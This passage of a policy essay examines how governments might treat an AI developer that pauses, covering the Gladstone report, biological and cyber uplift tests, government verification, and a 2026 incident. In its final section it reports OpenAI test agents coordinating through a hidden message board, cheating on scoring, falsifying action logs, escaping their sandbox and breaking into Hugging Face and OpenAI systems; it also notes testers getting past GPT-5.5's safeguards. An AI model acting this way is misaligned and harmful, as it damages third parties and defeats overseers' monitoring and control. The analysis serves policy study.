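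The example thresholds were the most disputed part. As Mowshowitz read them, the second of four tiers began at 10²³ operations and the third at 10²⁴, and developers of third-tier models would have to guard the weights. A score of 70% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for AI models, could also put a model in the third tier. At 10²⁵ operations, training would be temporarily forbidden because of the risk of losing control. That would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale. In a reply under his review, someone who had worked on the report said that all the numbers were meant to illustrate how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, not as recommendations. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat such numbers as proposals anyway.

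### What the plan implies for a company that stops

In this plan, slower development is a security measure. It would give the government time to prepare, and a cap on training would "moderate race dynamics between all AI developers", in words that TIME quotes. The word "all" matters for the backlash thesis because a cap would bind every American developer at once, while the chip controls are meant to hold back foreign ones. A company that pauses training on its own restrains neither group, so an official could agree with the whole plan and still think that the company had merely dropped out of the race.

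A pause's effect on the breakout timeline depends on the kind of pause. A pause in training does not lengthen the time a rival needs to match today's best model. But if the leading company pauses training, the best model stops improving for a while, which gives planners longer to prepare for what already exists. A pause in release has a bigger effect if the company was going to publish the weights, because anyone who can download a model has a breakout time of zero, as does anyone who steals it.

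If the government could not impose the interim rules, the plan's fallback was to ask the labs to follow them voluntarily. Mowshowitz wrote that the major labs would not agree to a voluntary pause without much stronger evidence that one was necessary. The request would have gone to all the labs together, so even the fallback was closer to a coordinated slowdown than to a unilateral pause.

Another provision comes closer to rewarding a single firm for caution. A developer whose model fell below the third tier could opt into that tier's stricter rules and in return avoid strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. This protection could be extended to a company that pauses, though that was apparently not the intention.

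They did not want AI development to stop. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the question was how to introduce "common-sense safeguards", not whether to stop, and he told VentureBeat that a full stop was unrealistic. He also expected many executives and staff at the labs to welcome government rules, which would relieve the pressure on them to cut corners. This concerns labs welcoming government action rather than governments welcoming a pause, and he gave no opinion on how officials would treat a lab that relieved the pressure by itself.

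According to Mowshowitz, the Gladstone report concedes that its rules would reduce competitiveness somewhat, but answers the fear of falling behind by arguing that they would affect only a small part of American AI work and that better security would favour the United States, because foreigners could no longer catch up by stealing. The State Department thus had the argument about losing a lead through theft in early 2024, well before the current disputes about pausing.

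### Objections to the report

The first objection was that no American government would adopt a cap on training. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that adoption was "extremely unlikely" without some kind of external shock. Washington's approach at the time was to require more transparency above certain levels of computing power without forbidding anything. Allen also wondered whether a ban on publishing weights would send open-source developers to Europe. Mowshowitz, who agreed with much of the report's diagnosis, thought the example thresholds would badly damage American competitiveness. He also found no explanation of why China would join the international regime, or what would happen if it did not.

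There were also legal doubts. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the Constitution, including the First Amendment, significantly constrains both model licensing and the classification of AI research. A voluntary pause raises none of these problems, which gives an official who wants a dangerous project to stop quickly one practical reason to prefer it.

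Other critics attacked the evidence. The report gave estimates of between 4% and 20% for the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. It warned that these figures were informal and probably biased, Egan reports. One of the Harris brothers later said that they came from only five to ten people (Krietzberg 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). The report also admitted that there was no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the White House on technology in 2021, had already dismissed this line of argument in 2023, saying "There's no science in X risk" (the risk of human extinction from AI).

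The lack of direct evidence is a weaker objection now than it was in 2024, because OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The complaint about selection still holds. Mowshowitz pointed out that the report's most alarming stories from inside the labs came from three people, and that a sceptic could fairly assume they were the three most worried of the two hundred interviewed. He wanted to know what percentage of the interviewees thought their lab was unprepared. Jeremie Harris did not give that figure when he described how the team chose them.

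The people who wrote the report also had interests of their own. TIME noted that parts of the plan recommend heavy government spending on educating officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business. Beall had left the company before the report came out, and on the day it was published he launched a super PAC, a political fundraising group, to campaign for AI safety laws. The Harris brothers replied that they had founded Gladstone to give officials advice that was independent of big technology companies and ideological groups. They had also gone through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme, when Sam Altman ran it, and told TIME that they had grown up with the industry's philosophy of moving fast. The writers were already persuaded, and had been trying to persuade officials for over a year before the State Department paid them, though none of this shows that the analysis is wrong.

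### What became of the proposals

One can compare the plan with later policies, but it is hard to credit any of them to Gladstone because many people were proposing similar measures.

The federal government later adopted a strategy with a very different emphasis. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recounts that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and was billed as a roadmap to victory. A year later, most of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so the Gladstone plan's central proposal is, on paper, absent from federal policy.

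In practice the gap may be smaller. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 add up to a de facto licensing regime, although no single step creates one. The clearest case is the June export-control order against Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) explains that the order took the form of a licence requirement. Two years earlier, Bullock and colleagues had listed export control rules, the Defense Production Act and the law on international economic emergencies among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier models.

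FRONTIER, a 2026 bill in Congress, includes similar emergency powers, along with independent audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. None of these measures includes anything like the proposed cap on training. Officials have been more willing to control who can use a finished model than to forbid anyone to build one, which suggests that they would accept a pause in release more readily than a pause in training.

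### The 2025 report on a superintelligence project

A year after the State Department report, the Harris brothers published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which examines how the United States could run a national programme to build superintelligence. They wrote it without Beall, and it makes no mention of a government client. They spent twelve months on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers. Long passages of the report are blacked out.

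The new report focuses much more on beating China, but some of its reasoning supports the case for a pause. It says that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so a breakthrough in California could reach the Chinese military before it reaches the Pentagon. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose", the report says. It calls for securing the labs before making progress towards superintelligence, because without strong security faster American work would help China at least as much as the United States.

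If this is right, c in the previous section's inequality falls close to zero for a company that pauses training to repair its defences. But the claim rests largely on interviews, and Mowshowitz had observed in 2024 that no stolen frontier model was publicly known to have turned up anywhere. The report also says that Chinese labs would be serious contenders even without espionage, so a pause would still let them gain some ground. A more cautious claim is that officials who believe the labs are leaking should worry less about months lost to a pause than officials who do not.

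Harris and Harris report that researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%. They base this on conversations with 12 current or former lab researchers, and found no noticeable difference between those with a financial stake in the labs and those without. They take this lack of difference as evidence against the suspicion that the worry is a ploy by big companies to win favourable regulation, though a sample of 12 is weak evidence.

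They also want a national project to be able to halt development in three situations: a serious security breach, technical evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions, or signs that oversight of the project is failing. All three amount to triggering findings, which they consider good reasons to stop despite their strong views on beating China. Good intelligence about China might even allow the United States to choose not to build superintelligence at all. They would leave the decision to the project's chain of command because they do not trust company executives to make it. Many of the lab insiders they interviewed doubted that their own leaders would act on signs of deception by an AI system, and expected a superficial fix followed by a quick release.

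They want the longest possible lead over China partly because it would leave more time to solve the problem of control before anyone else reached superintelligence. By that reasoning, a country could use its lead to pause. An official who accepts this would tolerate a pause if America were two years ahead but resist the same pause if it were two months ahead.

The assessments offer little hope for a coordinated slowdown. The 2024 plan ended with a proposed treaty and international agency. But in 2025 the brothers wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, because there was too little trust. Any agreement would need technical ways to check compliance, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into chips, and these were years away. Players in RAND's exercise were more interested in China's help, but only in the middle of a disaster.

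The interviews by Harris and Harris also bear on whether officials would believe a company's finding. They report that some labs use policy staff to filter what the government hears and forbid researchers to speak to officials directly. They recommend protected channels between officials and the labs' technical staff. A company that wants officials to take its pause seriously could open such a channel itself and let government scientists question the people who ran the test.

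### Other assessments

In October 2023, while the Gladstone team was still working, the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reported on what AI means for arms control, nonproliferation and the verification of agreements. These are matters between states, so they bear on whether governments could police a coordinated slowdown, and only distantly on how to treat a company that stops.

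*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, was written for policymakers, though no government commissioned it. Its writers are well known to security officials: Philip Zelikow, a Hoover fellow; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Jason Matheny, president of RAND; and Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote the paper on deterrence discussed earlier. Gladstone gives equal weight to weaponization and loss of control, while the Hoover paper concentrates on what hostile people could do with frontier AI. Its writers want the United States to build a coalition of allies to defend against such uses, and they want democracies to keep their lead in the technology.

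A pause in training would conflict with that last aim, but a pause in release is easier to reconcile with their advice. They say governments should, at a minimum, be able to evaluate the dangers of powerful open-weight models independently before anyone deploys them. A developer that held back its weights for government testing would roughly be following that advice. They would presumably want its researchers to keep working on the next model in the meantime.

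Mowshowitz explains this emphasis on enemies by arguing that nearly everyone in national security responds only to specific, concrete scenarios, and that many can imagine only scenarios with a foreign human adversary. He exaggerates, since MI5's director general has publicly raised the prospect of AI systems that evade human control. Even so, a developer with a finding about loss of control will probably be taken more seriously if it can point to the particular network its model broke into than if it describes a general tendency to seek power.

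Official assessments of the past two years rely less on interviews. Britain's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, based on its own evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems since late 2023. Its main warning, according to *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025), is that safeguards lag behind growing risks. Because the institute is a government body reporting its own measurements, a British minister could not dismiss the report as a contractor's opinion. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service's report of July 2026 sets out options without recommending one. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AGI.

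### How much a commission reveals about a government

The State Department's decision to order the Gladstone report is some evidence that, before ChatGPT existed, its bureau responsible for weapons of mass destruction thought AI might belong in that category. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that policymakers at the time consistently took the risks seriously but did not know what to do about them, and that opinion became polarised later. The security agencies were therefore already familiar with the idea that advanced AI is a danger to the state, and a developer that pauses would not have to explain it from the beginning.

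Commissioning a report does not commit a government to its recommendations, though, and $250,000 is a small sum for a department of that size. The State Department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the list. When CNN asked the White House about the report, a spokeswoman praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. The statement that Egan quotes does not mention licences or a cap on training. An office that exists to stop dangerous technology from spreading is also more likely to ask for a report like this than the parts of the Pentagon that buy AI, so its interest is not evidence that they are interested too.

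The comments that government specialists made in Gladstone's workshops would be better evidence than the report itself, because they would show which recommendations people with security responsibilities were willing to defend. Changes to budgets and legal powers would be better still. The 2024 report had little traceable effect on either, and the administration then in office did not introduce licensing, although the report drew on two hundred interviews. By contrast, the Center for American Progress says that a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, triggered the executive order of June 2026. The administration that issued the order had promised to win the AI race, but it began reviewing models after seeing what Mythos could do to computer networks.

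## Tests of biological and cyber capability

Gladstone asked people how dangerous AI might become, whereas a capability test measures what a particular model can do now. A developer that paused would probably cite a test result as its reason.

Testers first choose a task that stands in for part of an attack, such as planning laboratory work or breaking into a simulated network. They also need a comparison, because a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds no danger. In an uplift trial, one group uses an AI model and the internet, another uses only the internet, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Someone must then decide how large an uplift matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures uplift against what an attacker could do with other publicly available research and tools, and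 covers only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April 2026, more than a dozen specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant that it offered insights few experts could provide. Anthropic takes a median of 2 as a sign that a model has reached the lower of its two thresholds, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. It considers the higher threshold plausibly crossed if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, which indicated that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

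### Biological uplift

The largest laboratory trial found that AI helped novices little. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Using a harmless virus, the participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

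The AI group did do better on some measures. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

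So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 5.2% and 6.6% figures therefore do not rule out an uplift that would worry a security agency, although an official who wants to dismiss a developer's warning can quote them.

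AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer than with hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. The two trials used models of roughly the same generation, which suggests that most of the gap between their results comes from the difference between answering questions and doing hands-on work.

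Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more worried about novices using AI than the American laboratory trial would suggest. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and checked this in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

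Trained biologists may be a more realistic danger than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the plan fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of them, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the Mythos Preview average fell short of Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8 mistakes.

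Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the higher threshold. It judged that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again put the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. One of three chemistry experts found it almost useless, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, points out that the judgement depends heavily on tests that people run by hand. A few experts' opinions could therefore decide whether a developer announces a finding.

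So far, Anthropic has responded to biological test results by adding safeguards while continuing to build stronger models. Zhang and colleagues note that trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. For models that may cross the lower threshold, Anthropic filters conversations as they happen, vets customers who want exemptions from the filters, and guards the weights against theft. It also restricted the use of Mythos 5 for biology research that could be used for both good and harm, and it kept those restrictions for Mythos 5.1.

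The US government has officially accepted that AI poses a biological danger. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is mainly about winning the AI race, warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make pathogens. It called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including those from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Screening works whichever model an attacker uses, even one that can no longer be withdrawn. But it also lowers q, the probability of harm in the earlier inequality, so an official who trusts the screening will see less need for a developer to pause.

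### Cyber capability

Cyber tests have produced clearer results. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, though with so few attempts the improvement could be chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first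 model AISI had seen complete Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts.

These networks were easier targets than well-defended ones because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say how it would perform against good defences. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems.

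AISI also tracks the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, up from almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. The next step seems to have been smaller. In its own tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, and it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

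Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests but caused much less alarm when OpenAI launched it, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This is a reasonable complaint about publicity, but the ability is no less dangerous when two companies have it, since criminals then have two sets of safeguards to attack. AISI took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

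By late 2026, security agencies were reporting attacks as well as test results. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to other models from illicit resellers. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

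The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the British agency did not think they were new in kind. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. AISI's advice after testing Mythos Preview was similar: install updates, control access and keep logs. An agency that believes ordinary precautions work will probably tell hospitals to update their software before it asks a developer to stop. It might still welcome a pause in release, since hospitals are slow to update.

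### How the government checks a finding

On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department said that CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can examine the companies' models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities that the safeguards would hide. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

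Staff from other agencies can take part, and the interagency TRAINS Taskforce gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This should let evaluators compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or government networks, which they could not share with a company. A developer might then learn that the government considers its model dangerous, but not exactly why.

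Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, and both had since accepted updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Axios described the new agreements as a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. The agreements give officials no veto, and Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could influence when and how a model came out. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quotes Microsoft's Natasha Crampton as saying that ongoing testing was essential to building trust in the technology.

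Repeating a developer's test can change an official's estimate a great deal. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is truly dangerous. A company that enjoys publicity might announce a danger 90% of the time when the danger is real and 45% of the time when it is not. After the announcement, the official should put the chance of danger at

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ 46%

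If a government test detects a real danger just as often but gives a false alarm only 10% of the time, a positive result from that test alone would raise the 30% to 79%, and a negative result would lower it to about 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer with a strong finding should want the government to repeat the test, and why one with a weak finding should be nervous about it.

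*That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes how governments facing disagreement over Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview decided that they needed independent verification. AISI had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones. Its results supported the claim of a large advance but did not show that the model could defeat good defences. AISI also found that GPT-5.5 was close behind. Independent testing can therefore confirm that a danger is real and also show that a pause by one company would remove little of it.

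Cyber findings are much cheaper to check than biological ones. Each long attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at a simulated network cost AISI about $85. The American laboratory trial involved 153 people over eight weeks and still could not detect a moderate effect. An agency can quickly test what a model knows about biology, but finding out whether that knowledge helps anyone in a laboratory takes longer than most developers would want to wait.

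CAISI's tests also serve more than one purpose. NIST says the agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of international competition. An official could learn from the same evaluation that a model is dangerous and that it is well ahead of its Chinese rivals. The official could then decide that America is far enough ahead to pause, or that pausing would waste its lead.

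### A danger to one agency and a tool to another

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing them. By contrast, the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model while the company was keeping it from the public. The government should therefore give up less in a pause prompted by AI's ability to help make biological weapons than in one prompted by its ability to hack.

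Biodefence does not fit this contrast well. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could help protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three specialists' teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but each team finished in 16 hours. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell which plans were the specialists'.

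The sample was only six teams, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. Still, an agriculture or health department facing an outbreak would want that help, and the Convention allows research for protective purposes. If a developer stopped training because of a biological finding, it would delay a useful defence as well as a danger.

A pause in release would hinder biodefenders less. Anthropic releases the same model weights in two versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The public gets Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted life scientists can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. During a pause, a company could similarly keep a model off the market but give it to government laboratories. The NSA could get a hacking model on the same terms, so special access is possible for cyber as well as biology.

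The clearer difference is that an attacker's skills are more useful to defenders in cybersecurity than in biology. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can fix it, so a model that is good at hacking is also good at protecting software. Fable 5.1, unlike its predecessor, lets all users search source code for flaws. Knowing how to make a pathogen is less help in stopping one, because people still have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Security agencies therefore have a stronger reason to want defenders to get a hacking model quickly than to want a model that can design pathogens.

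Some states may not have given up biological weapons. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Biological uplift would be useful to such governments, as hacking is to the NSA. This gives American officials more reason to worry about stolen weights, and to accept a pause while a company improves its security. It also gives them reason to resist a long pause in training, if they fear that a hostile state will build a similar model and that America will need better defences against it.

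Not every government agency benefits from an AI model that can hack. A country with old hospital computers and a small intelligence service could lose more to criminals using the model than its spies would gain from it. Even in the United States, the people who protect local utilities have no use for a tool that breaks into foreign networks.

### If open models catch up

An official might accept a test finding but still call a pause pointless because anyone will soon be able to download a model with the same capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* offers some evidence of how long that takes for cyber capability, comparing two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed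 model just under seven months older. For most of 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. The institute estimated that a long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

A pause in release can still be useful if open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, but the gap limits what the pause can achieve. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If a developer withholds a new model from the public for three months, defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals have either that model or an open equivalent. A year-long pause would outlast the gap, so criminals could download an open equivalent before the pause ended.

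If open models took four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, they would have done so between August and November. Britain's cyber agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, but the evidence is too weak to connect the two. The agency did not consider the attacks novel, and AISI had warned that open models' earlier lag did not predict whether they would match the recent advances by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

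Biology lacks a comparable estimate, and AISI said that its cyber results did not apply to other capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The report concluded that neither model materially helps novices, though the sample was small, one score was extreme, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. If the conclusion is right, by holding back a model that did materially help novices, a developer would deny them help they could not get from Kimi K3.

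A model's measured risk depends on what it is compared with. Beam's developer measured risk against Kimi K3, because it wanted to know what its own release would add. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. Suppose people succeed at some dangerous task 5% of the time with the tools of 2023, 20% with the best open model and 22% with a new closed one. The new model adds two percentage points by the first method and 17 by the second. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to hold back a single model, since the open one is already available. But an agency that looked only at that figure could approve one model after another while the total danger rose. The larger figure is a better guide to whether the country needs a common rule for all developers.

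The argument about open models is strongest against a long pause over cyber capability, where the gap between open and closed models is short and has been shrinking. A company that pauses over biology can answer that nobody has shown how soon an open model will offer the same help.

### What test scores reveal about officials

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, so it measures the model's effect on a possible attacker, not how an official would react to the result. Measuring that reaction would require an experiment in which all the officials received the same finding, but only some were also told that the company had paused. Exercises like RAND's could be adapted to do this.

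Without that experiment, the best evidence is how governments acted after seeing a result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar AISI scores, but the companies released them differently. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, nobody stopped it, and the June export controls did not cover it. The scores alone cannot explain this, because officials also responded to the circumstances of a release, how a company described its model, and their earlier disputes with that company.

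The timing is weak evidence that cyber results can change policy. The Washington Examiner links the push for tighter oversight to concern among President Trump's technology advisers about Mythos's ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and does not mention biology. Officials may be more easily convinced by a danger they can watch on a screen, or by one that interests the agencies that advise them. Or the advisers may have been responding to what Anthropic emphasised, since the company had given cyber capability as its main reason for holding Mythos Preview back.

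Governments also keep many of their reactions private. AISI mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies before it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI has tested models that the public has never seen. A developer may already have delayed one of them after talking privately with officials who welcomed the delay, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

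## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits

From July 2026, several developers had to report actions their AI agents had taken without being asked, such as leaving a test and entering other organisations' computers. These reports describe what agents had already done, whereas a test score describes what a model could do if someone misused it.

When an AI agent acts outside its limits, security agencies can classify the incident in three ways, and their choice affects whether they would welcome a pause. If they call it a loss of control, the problem is the technology itself, which is a reason to pause development until somebody understands it. If they call it a computer crime, the remedy is to prosecute or sue. If they call it poor engineering, the developer needs better isolation and monitoring but can otherwise continue.

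### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, each with a hidden string of data to retrieve. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700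 agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out the hidden strings by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the strings were obtained, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

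The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in. OpenAI describes a different agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained internal credentials and some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The agents then attacked OpenAI itself and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

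Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had set up their message board, and the company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). An OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how much that mattered. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses since May.

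Whether this was a loss of control is arguable. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions. The company could stop the test runs once it knew about the problem, but it did not know for 11 days. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", without saying that this was one.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. But Axios reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in late July, pushing for the quick release of the company's newest model.

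### How officials labelled it

Federal agencies said little in public. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). When reporters asked President Trump about controls the following week, he said "I don't want to restrict" and that whoever wins with AI is going to win (The Daily Signal, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). He answered a question about a break-in by talking about the AI race, as the backlash thesis would predict.

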